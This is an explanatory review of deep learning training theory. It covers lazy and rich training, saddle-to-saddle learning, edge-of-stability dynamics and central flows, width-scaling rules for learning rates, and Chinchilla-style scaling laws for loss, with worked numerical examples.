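Training is called lazy when the kernel barely changes and rich when the network's features change substantially. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks across a range of initializations between the two, set by the relative size of the layers' weights.

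Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that even a narrow network can train lazily. They multiplied the network's output by a constant α, divided the loss by α², and set the initial output to zero. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights changes the output enough to fit the data, so the features barely change during training. The distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

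Simon and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, in which a "student" network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the student's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. In a 100-dimensional version, Chizat and colleagues found that students trained more lazily had higher test error.

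They also trained wide image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A VGG-11 network reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training but only 61.7% with lazy training, and for a ResNet the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps exaggerate the value of learning features. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, because some directions in the linearized problem were so shallow that gradient descent made little progress along them. Other researchers had reached 77.4% with a linearized network designed to avoid this problem, and 84.2% with a linear method on random features. Learning features therefore still seems to give a large improvement on this task, of roughly 5 to 14 points.

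Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks. It may describe finetuning better, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the linearized regime during finetuning. For pretraining, most theorists now study rich training. Networks can also learn features in the infinite-width limit if their output is scaled down faster with width than in lazy training. The maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for scaling hyperparameters, builds on the same idea.

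### Learning one feature at a time

Between its two jumps, the network in the two-mode example sits near a point where it has learned the stronger mode and almost nothing of the weaker one. The gradient there is nearly zero, but the loss still falls in some directions, so the point is a saddle. Training that moves from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle learning. Several groups have been studying when networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights learn this way.

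One approach keeps the network realistic and simplifies the task. In a multi-index model, the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input, say 3 out of 1,000. Theorists have proved that a network that can turn its neurons towards those directions needs fewer examples than a kernel method, which cannot adapt in this way. Theorists can often describe training with a few numbers, such as the overlap between the neurons and the relevant directions. Most of these proofs assume that the inputs are random noise with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution.

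Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, simplified training instead. They treat each neuron in a two-layer network as either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. During a plateau in the loss, each dormant neuron's weights turn independently towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The first neuron to grow large becomes active, and the active neurons then reduce the loss together as far as they can. The dormant neurons then turn in new directions, determined by the error that remains. Alternating these two steps gives the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss.

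Kunin and colleagues tried this on addition modulo 20, in which 15 + 7 makes 2. They represented each number by a shifted copy of one wave pattern built from three cosines with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the theory, the network learns the cosine with the largest coefficient first, and the loss on each plateau is the sum of the squares of the coefficients not yet learned, divided by 20. The predicted plateaus are therefore about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31, after which the loss reaches zero. The minimum time before a cosine can appear grows with the inverse cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient multiplies that time by eight.

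An 18-neuron network learned the cosines in this order, and its training closely followed the approximation. The theory predicts the order from the data alone, but not the exact timing, so Kunin and colleagues had to simulate the approximation from the network's own starting weights to get the full curves. They proved convergence to gradient flow only for one very simple type of linear network.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) asked why different architectures learn in stages. They showed that any solution where training can stop in a narrow network is also one where it can stop in a wider network, for instance with the extra units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) set to zero. A wide network can therefore pause at a solution that needs only one unit, then at one that needs two.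 This gives a precise meaning to the idea that networks learn simple solutions first, with simple meaning that a solution needs few units, but whether large models do so has to be measured.

Zhang and colleagues found that the stages can have two different causes. They come from the data in linear networks, because stronger modes grow faster, and from the random starting weights in linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers. In linear attention, a head's size v grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so a small lead becomes much larger. If one head starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the second is still below 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

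Adding neurons to a linear network should do little to shorten its plateaus, but adding heads to linear attention should shorten them, because the leading heads will tend to start closer together. Making all the modes equally strong should remove every plateau but the first in a linear network, but only shorten the plateaus in linear attention. Simulations confirmed all these predictions. The theory also implied that a linear network whose large starting weights contain only a few modes would improve immediately and reach its plateaus later. Simulations showed this pattern too, and Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier report of it.

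Tanh networks are an exception. Their neurons are nearly linear when the weights are small, so they start out behaving like a linear network, but nothing then leads them to the next saddle. They probably do not, in general, learn by moving from saddle to saddle, which is another reason not to conclude too much from the tanh simulation of Saxe and colleagues.

These solutions cover training only in two-layer networks. For deeper networks, most results concern the first escape, when the network leaves the saddle at zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long this takes when the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Up to a constant factor, the wait is

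- 1/Γ for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- 1/(Γ ε^(r−2)) for r of 3 or more

where Γ measures the linear correlation between the inputs and the correct answers. With four small layers, making the starting weights ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer, however many ordinary layers follow. For each r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant at the smallest value of ε and used it to predict the wait at other values. The predictions closely matched simulations from 12 random starts.

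They also found that when the target contains several features, the network begins to learn them all in the same escape. This fits with the staged learning in other models, because this network has a single output. The correlation between its inputs and output is therefore one direction, so there is only one mode to learn at first.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the same escape in deep networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. They proved that along the best escape direction, the weights in the deeper layers tend towards a single mode. The largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so the ratio is at least 2 in the sixteenth layer. In a small attention model, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that the weights controlling attention stay close to zero throughout the first stage of training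 while other weights develop structure.

### Why the results may not carry over

A solvable model can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. For example, two multiplied weights with small initial values can produce abrupt learning without any change in the data or the learning rate. A language model's sudden acquisition of an ability therefore need not mean that anything unusual happened at that step. But other mechanisms could produce the same curve, so a similar shape is weak evidence for this one. The predictions of Zhang and colleagues about width and data would be a better test, because they differ depending on the cause.

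Another reason for doubt is that real loss curves often have no visible steps, as Kunin and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that many small steps might add up to a smooth curve, an idea also found in some theories of scaling laws, but the steps would then be much harder to check.

The order of learning also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow, which learns the heads of a linear attention model one at a time, with an idealized version of Muon. Muon is an optimizer that rescales each matrix update so that all its directions have about the same size. In the two-mode example, such updates would make the weights for both modes grow at the same constant speed. The weaker mode would then finish first, the opposite of what a forecast based on plain gradient descent would predict, because its weights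 would only have to reach 1, while those of the stronger mode would have to reach about 1.7.

The biggest gap is in the theory of data. Each solvable model needs only a short summary of its training data, such as the strengths of the modes, the kernel's eigenvalues, a few Fourier coefficients or Γ. Researchers usually know the summary because they built the dataset. In the lazy case they can also measure it on real data, which is largely why the predictions of test error work. For rich training on natural text, nobody knows what the summary should contain.

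Correlations between inputs and answers don't capture everything a nonlinear network can learn. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and the correct answer is their product. The answer is uncorrelated with either input, so s and Γ are both zero. A linear network would learn nothing, and the escape law of Rawal and DeWeese would not apply, but an ordinary nonlinear network can learn the rule. Language has many dependencies like this. In a film review, "not" reverses both "good" and "bad", so a reader can infer little about the verdict from it without the other words.

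Simon and colleagues concede that each nonlinear model describes only part of learning and that no framework unites them. The two-layer formula gives the time when a network will learn a mode, but only if s is already known. Nobody can yet say what would correspond to s in Olmo 3's training text.

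## Theories of the learning rate and of model width

The solvable models need a summary of the data, and nobody can yet write one down for natural text. Theories of the learning rate and of width don't need this summary. Theories of the learning rate use direct measurements of the loss's curvature, whatever data produced it, while theories of width work out how sums over many neurons grow as a network gets wider. Both apply to ordinary networks, and several of their predictions have held up in experiments.

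### The stability limit

The one-weight network from the first section had a limit: at any learning rate above 0.25, its error grew instead of shrinking. The limit comes from the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. For a quadratic loss ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature, the slope is λx. A step of gradient descent then gives

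x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλx(t) = (1 − ηλ)x(t)

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. The one-weight loss (2w − 6)² has a curvature of 8, so its learning rate limit is 2/8 = 0.25.

With more than one weight, the curvature differs from direction to direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures, and its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. For a quadratic loss with curvatures of 20 and 1, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a curvature limit of about 22, so the weights converge in both directions. Raising the learning rate to 0.11 lowers the limit to about 18, so the weights diverge along the steep direction but still converge along the gentle one.

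A quadratic approximates a neural network's loss near any one point, so the conventional advice was to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that successful training runs routinely violate this advice. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from the whole training set at every step.

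One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose to 2/0.01 = 200, a rise they call progressive sharpening. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss shot up. On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at about 200. This regime is called the edge of stability.

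Changing the learning rate can control the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. They found the edge of stability in eleven small image networks, each trained with two different loss functions, and in a transformer that learned to predict text. It also appears with momentum, a method in which each step includes part of the previous one, but the sharpness settles at a different limit. For classical momentum with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, that limit is 380.

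Developers could avoid the edge of stability by using a very small learning rate, but training would take much longer. In a VGG network trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the sharpness would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if nothing limited it. To stay stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took at a learning rate of 0.16.

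The rise in sharpness, called progressive sharpening, is the least understood part. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved it occurs in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones. So the theory predicts the level at which sharpness will stop rising, but not whether or when a network will reach it.

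### How an unstable run recovers

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why these runs don't blow up. A loss with two weights is enough to show the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − y

This loss describes a valley that runs in the y direction, with its floor at x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the floor slopes down towards larger y, so the walls get steeper as training moves along it. One step of gradient descent gives

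x(t+1) = (1 − ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(1 − x(t)²/2)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, y is just under 200 and x is small. At first y rises by about 0.01 per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude (by 5% per step when y is 205). When x² exceeds 2, y begins to fall, because high on the valley's steep walls the downhill direction leads back towards the flatter part of the valley. Eventually y drops below 200, x shrinks, and the cycle begins again.

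In a real network, let u be the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The term xSu changes sign with x, so it largely cancels over two steps. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so each swing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Standard analyses of gradient descent miss this effect because it comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and they stop at the second.

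Damian and colleagues proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if sharpness could not exceed 2/η. The mechanism works for a large class of loss functions, not only those of neural networks, provided that something keeps pushing the sharpness up. However, their analysis covers only the case where one direction reaches the limit, and in most runs several do.

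### Averaging out the oscillations

When several directions are at the limit, their oscillations affect one another and the exact path is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore set out to predict only the average path. They call the resulting equation a central flow. With one direction at the limit, it is

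dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. The second term is a penalty on curvature, and its strength follows from the observation that the sharpness holds still at the edge. Let α = −∇L · ∇S, which measures how strongly ordinary training pushes the sharpness up, and let β be the squared length of ∇S. Under the flow, the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²β), which is zero when

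σ² = 2α/β

In the valley example, α and β are both 1, so σ² is 2, which is also the value of x² at which y stopped rising. When several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely. Below the limit, the penalty is zero, which leaves ordinary gradient flow.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six small architectures, including a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a sequence transformer. They trained the image networks on part of CIFAR-10 and the others to sort sequences. When started from the same weights, the central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent over long runs, whereas plain gradient flow drifted away from it after training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillation in each sharp direction. In one stretch of the vision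 transformer's training, the weights oscillated along three directions at once in a seemingly erratic way, and the central flow predicted the average size of all three oscillations.

This is impressive for a theory with no fitted constants, but the match gets worse as the learning rate rises. It is also worse when the loss has large spikes, when the network contains non-smooth parts such as ReLU neurons, and when the loss is cross-entropy, which language models use.

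Calculating the flow also takes much more compute than training the network, because it requires repeated estimates of the sharpest directions and of some third derivatives. The flow is therefore impractical for forecasting training but useful for explaining it. For example, it shows that the learning rate both sets the speed of full-batch training and confines it to the region where the sharpness is below 2/η.

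The flow also allows experiments that are impossible on the original run. RMSProp is an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size, and its oscillations produce a similar penalty on curvature. When Cohen and colleagues removed this penalty from the flow for RMSProp, the weights moved into sharper regions, the steps got smaller and the loss fell more slowly. So part of RMSProp's speed comes from moving towards regions where it can take larger steps.

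The original derivation was informal. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derived the same flow as a limit in which the valley walls are very steep compared with the slope of the floor. This isn't a rigorous proof either, and Berthier notes that the flow can fail in artificial cases. One such case is the two-weight valley with x starting at exactly zero, where x stays at zero and y increases past 200 without limit. A slight slope in the x direction prevents this.

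The 2024 version didn't cover momentum, which most practical optimizers use. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for momentum and for Adam, a widely used optimizer that combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. These flows tracked real runs on small networks. The paper also shows how the central flow relates to rod flow, an alternative that follows the midpoint and the length of the jump between consecutive steps. Rod flow averages out only the flips from one wall to the other, so it still shows the sharpness overshooting its limit and swinging back. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents another model that keeps these swings. On a convolutional network, both this model and the central flow matched gradient descent closely, which suggests that the swings have little effect on where training ends.

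### Small batches

Almost nobody trains large models with full-batch gradient descent. When each step uses a small random batch, the sharpness usually stays below 2/η instead of settling there, and smaller batches keep it lower.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle there. Each batch B has its own loss, with a gradient g and a Hessian H. Their batch sharpness is

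E[gᵀHg] / E[|g|²]

where E stands for the average over batches. It measures how curved each batch's loss is in the direction in which that batch moves the weights. On subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a dataset of house numbers, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it, whatever the batch size.

Small-batch training always oscillates, even on gently curved losses, so oscillation alone doesn't show that a run has reached an edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished noise from instability by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through a run. If they did this after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss rose sharply. If they did it earlier, the oscillation grew only somewhat and settled again.

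This left open why the ordinary sharpness stops where it does. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, answered with the equations for self-stabilization. The sharpness can hold steady only if the mean squared oscillation is 2α/β, as in the central flow. But the random choice of batch adds η²v to it at every step, where v is the variance of the gradient along the sharpest direction. The oscillation therefore keeps its size only if the sharpness sits slightly below the limit, so that each step removes as much as the noise adds. The resulting gap is

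2/η − S ≈ ηβv / (4α)

Halving the batch size doubles v, so it should double the gap. Measured gaps agreed with the formula in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. But the formula needs measured values of α, β and v, which all change during training, so it explains the level of the sharpness better than it forecasts it. Like the original theory, it assumes that only one direction is at the limit.

There is still no central flow for small-batch training. Cohen and colleagues were unsure whether a small-batch run oscillates around any smooth, non-random path. They thought an equation might predict the loss curve or the network's outputs even if it couldn't predict the weights.

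Developers have rules for adjusting the learning rate when they change the batch size. In plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the training path almost unchanged for the same number of training examples. For Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so it should double when the batch size quadruples. Simon and colleagues trace the theory behind these rules to equations that treat training as a smooth path plus random noise. With a full batch, the noise disappears and the equations reduce to gradient flow, which fails at the edge of stability, so they can't be accurate at every batch size. The rules also don't determine which batch size to choose. Larger batches need fewer steps but more total computation, and the right balance depends on whether time or money is scarcer.

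### Why the best learning rate changes with width

With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a good rate for a small model is too high for a wider one. Being able to reuse the rate would be useful because trying several rates on a large model takes a lot of compute.

The reason is visible in a single neuron that adds up n inputs from the layer before:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

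A neuron with n inputs computes a sum s of n terms, each an input times its weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and s grows only in proportion to √n. Starting weights of about 1/√n therefore keep s about the same size at any width. During a training step, though, the weight changes all push s in the same direction, so their effects add up without cancelling. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient, so one step changes s by about nη. In a network sixteen times as wide, the same learning rate therefore changes each neuron's sum about sixteen times as much.

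Dividing the learning rate by the width n fixes this in the hidden layers. The first layer's learning rate should not be divided by n, because its neurons add up the network's input, whose size doesn't depend on the width.

Training also changes the hidden activations in line with the output weights, so the effects of these changes on the output add up. In a network of width n, if the output weights have the usual size of 1/√n and each activation changes by an amount that does not depend on n, the output changes by about √n, which grows without limit. One remedy is to let each activation change by only 1/√n, but then the features stop changing as the network gets wider, and training becomes lazy. The other is to start the output weights at about 1/n, which keeps the change in the output bounded while the activations still change.

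The maximal update parameterization uses the second remedy. The table gives its rules for training with Adam at width n.

| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | same at every width | same at every width |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

Suppose the best learning rate for the hidden layers of a network of width 256 is 0.004. For a network of width 4,096, which is sixteen times as wide, the rules give 0.00025 for the hidden layers and leave the input layer's rate unchanged.

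The general theory, called Tensor Programs, expresses each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ · nᶜ, and determines which exponents c give sensible training in an infinitely wide network. According to Simon and colleagues, if training neither blows up nor stalls, the features either freeze or keep changing as they do under the maximal update rules. Most tasks require a network to learn features, which leaves only the maximal update exponents. Developers still have to find the constant η₀ by trial, but they can do the trials on a small model.

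In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of various widths to predict Wikipedia text. With standard scaling, the best learning rate fell steadily as the width increased. With the maximal update rules, it stayed almost the same, so a search on a narrow model would have found a nearly optimal rate for a wide one.

### Real sizes, depth and experts

An exact result about infinitely wide networks doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate will transfer from small models to large ones at practical widths. It might approach its limit so slowly that a small model would be a poor guide to a large one. Many theorists assume that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and concede that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. It would be false if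 being finite gave networks some general advantage that they couldn't get any other way.

Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025) provide more direct evidence. As Simon and colleagues summarize these studies, under the maximal update rules a few spectral statistics, which are numbers calculated from the eigenvalues or singular values of large matrices, settle quickly as width increases and largely determine the best hyperparameters. This would partly explain why transfer works at widths far from infinite, but it doesn't explain why the statistics settle so fast.

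Depth requires its own rules because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which could grow with the number of layers. Dividing each layer's contribution by the square root of the depth would keep the total steady if the contributions were independent and random, but one would have to divide by the depth itself if they all pointed the same way. Theorists have worked out both limits, which lead to noticeably different solutions in transformers. Simon and colleagues don't think it's clear yet which limit matters more.

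Modern architectures can grow in other ways. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can add experts, enlarge them, or change how many each token uses. Attention layers can have more heads, larger heads or a longer context. Researchers were working on rules for these cases in 2025 and 2026, but how the different limits interact was still unclear. In some settings, the result depends on which aspect of the model is made infinitely large first.

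A more basic difficulty is that developers rarely increase a model's width alone. In compute-optimal training, they increase the amount of data along with the size of the model. A network of unlimited width can fit every example in a fixed dataset perfectly, unlike a language model that sees most of its text only once. Simon and colleagues expect that a full theory of transfer will have to let the model and the dataset grow together.

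### What the rules let developers choose

These theories come closer to design than anything in the previous section, because they let someone choose a property other than the loss in advance and produce it fairly reliably. For example, someone who wants a network with a sharpness of about 200 can usually get one by training with full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01.

Being able to choose a network's sharpness is not yet of much use, however. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues didn't know whether sharp solutions differ from flatter ones in any way that matters. Small batches, which lower the sharpness, often improve performance on new data, and large learning rates sometimes do too. But the central flow treats the loss as a black box. It includes a penalty on curvature but doesn't describe how that penalty affects what a network learns, so it can't explain how sharpness relates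 to a bias, a memorized passage or a harmful behavior.

The maximal update rules have the same limitation. They control how much a network's features can change during training, but not which features it learns. They would help a developer find a good learning rate for a large model equally well whether it writes secure or insecure code.

The rules may depend less on theory than their supporters suggest, even as a method of finding good settings. Critics of learning mechanics say that one can derive most of the rules from a simple linear network or find them by experiment. The first claim is largely right, since the argument above used little more than one neuron and the difference between sums that cancel and sums that don't. The general theory adds the proof that only two kinds of limit exist, so developers needn't look for a third.

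The second claim is harder to judge. Any developer who trained models of several widths would notice that the best learning rate fell as width increased, and could fit a curve to it. But a single curve for a single learning rate would not show that the input layer needs different treatment from the hidden layers. The table contains six exponents, and finding them all by trial would take many more runs than checking a set that someone had already derived.

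People also disagree about how much the rules matter in practice. Simon and colleagues list hyperparameter transfer as one way theory already helps people who train large models. Critics who have talked to engineers report that academic theories of this kind, including this one, haven't been useful for language models. Neither claim is strong evidence, because the first comes from the theory's advocates and the second is secondhand. A rule about width also covers only one of the changes that developers make. When the Olmo 3 team compared four learning rates for the first stage of post-training, the data had changed since pretraining but the model's width was the same.

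## Scaling laws for loss

Developers can use the maximal update rules to choose a learning rate for a large model, but not to predict its final loss. To forecast that loss with a scaling law, they train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their final losses and extend it.

### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one formula to the final losses of more than 400 language models:

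L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Both terms are power laws, so each doubling of N cuts A/N^α by the same percentage (about 21% if α is 0.35). Their sum is the reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more training can remove.

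The constants first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with those constants fitted them badly. One reason was that the original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and so stopped before it reached the best fit. The published margins of error were a sign of the problem, because margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

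The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The largest models in the original study had about 16 billion weights. To forecast the loss of one with 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, one substitutes N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹²:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/5,915 + 2085.43/27,737

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

This loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. The original unrounded constants give a loss of 1.921 for the same model and put E at 1.69 instead of 1.82, although both fits used largely the same runs. E is supposed to be the entropy of natural text, but it is only inferred from where the fitted curve flattens out, not measured directly.

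### Dividing a compute budget

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, since each weight takes part in about six operations per token. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger therefore means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent, so the best split is where

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test their analysis and compared it with Gopher, an existing DeepMind model trained with roughly the same compute. The table shows the corrected constants applied to both models.

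| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |

For Chinchilla, the two sides of the equation are 0.028 and 0.028, so the split between model size and training text is almost perfect. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so Gopher was too large and was trained on too little text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests, as Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted before training Chinchilla.

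With the corrected constants, the optimal split of Chinchilla's compute budget is about 73 billion weights and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per weight. With ten times the compute, the optimum has about 3.3 times as many weights and 3.1 times as many tokens, and the reducible loss is about a third lower. The uncorrected constants gave about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted both Chinchilla's design and the results of the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

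Two other methods estimate the best model size more directly. One takes the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. The other trains models of several sizes on the same compute budget and fits a parabola to their losses to find the lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the parabola method gives biased estimates even on artificial data without noise. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the method underestimated the best number of weights, an error equivalent to 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

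Before Chinchilla, developers followed a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down, which made short training runs look worse than they are. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap to how the earlier study counted parameters. It left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers, and its models were small enough for this to matter. Both studies had fitted smooth curves, but this difference in counting was enough to lead developers to train models that were too big.

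Many developers now deliberately depart from the best split. Olmo 3 7B was trained on nearly 850 tokens per weight in its first stage alone. A small model trained for a long time takes more compute to train than the best split would for the same loss, but less to run. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang et al., 2025) estimated that training on 234 tokens per weight takes 67% more compute than the best split for the same loss, but produces a model 62% smaller.

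### From the final loss to the whole curve

The formula gives only the final loss. Suppose that it also held partway through a run, with D as the number of tokens seen so far, which is roughly true if the learning rate stays constant. In a model with the best split, the data term at the end of training is always α/β times the size term, whatever the model's size. Let r = α/β, and let x be the fraction of the run completed. The reducible loss at x, divided by its final value, is then

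ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1)

N cancels, so models of every size should follow the same curve. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss would be 1.64 times its final value a tenth of the way through training and 1.14 times its final value halfway through.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found this pattern in practice and called it scaling collapse. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict chess moves and image data, and simpler networks on an artificial task. After this rescaling, the curves for different model sizes matched almost exactly.

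Most real runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss then no longer follows the formula along the way. The curves still coincided, and more closely than before. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model of the noise that comes from random batches. Training with a learning rate η holds the loss above the level it would have without noise:

L ≈ F + ¼ηV

F is the loss that noise-free training would have reached with the same sum of learning rates up to that point, and V is the gradient's variance from batch to batch, summed over all the weights. Lowering η removes the second part, which is why the loss drops at the end of a run. In measurements, the ratio of V to the reducible loss depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size. A learning-rate schedule therefore changes the loss curves of small and large models by the same proportion.

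To test this, Qiu and colleagues used runs with a constant learning rate to predict the loss under several other schedules, for different model sizes and lengths of training. They fitted one constant in place of the quarter and got 0.21. The predictions were very close, but they used gradient noise measured in the same runs whose loss they were predicting. The result therefore supports the explanation more than it shows that the method can forecast loss.

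The same model explains why lowering the learning rate tightens the collapse. Dividing each run's curve by that run's final loss cancels any random variation that lasts until the end of training. This leaves only the noise from the remaining steps, which is small when the learning rate is low. In the later part of training, rescaled curves from models of different sizes differed by less than the raw curves of a single model trained with different seeds.

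### Forecasting larger runs

Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras reproduced the collapse in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. They found that the number of tokens per weight and the shape of the learning rate schedule had to match across sizes, as did a third quantity set by weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which gradually erases the effects of old updates, so the final weights are in effect an average over a recent stretch of training. That stretch must be the same fraction of the run at every size. The fraction is 1/(ηλT), where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and T the number of steps. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in these respects, and their curves do not coincide.

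In November 2026, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, gave the shared curve an explicit form. If s(x) is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak, and S(x) is the area under s up to x, the curve is

Φ(x) = g(x)/g(1), with g(x) = a + 1/(S(x) + b) + c · s(x)

where a, b and c are fitted constants. The middle term falls as training accumulates, and the last is proportional to the current learning rate, much like the noise in the model of Qiu and colleagues. Bu and colleagues took the form from the theory of convex optimization, which deals with loss surfaces that have a single valley. Neural networks don't have such surfaces, but their loss curves often behave as if they did after the first few hundred steps, which the method leaves out.

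An ordinary scaling law supplies the final loss, L_end, and Φ supplies the path to it:

L(x) = L₀ + Φ(x) · (L_end − L₀)

L₀ is one more fitted constant, the same for all the runs. The recipe for keeping the runs comparable is short:

- Keep the number of tokens per weight, the shape of the schedule and the optimizer the same.
- Make the learning rate and the weight decay each proportional to 1/√T, so that a run four times as long uses half of each. This keeps ηλT constant.
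- Preferably keep the ratio of width to depth the same, and in mixture-of-experts models also the number of experts and how many of them each token uses.
- Start with models that are large enough, at least 2 billion weights when training on 20 tokens per weight.

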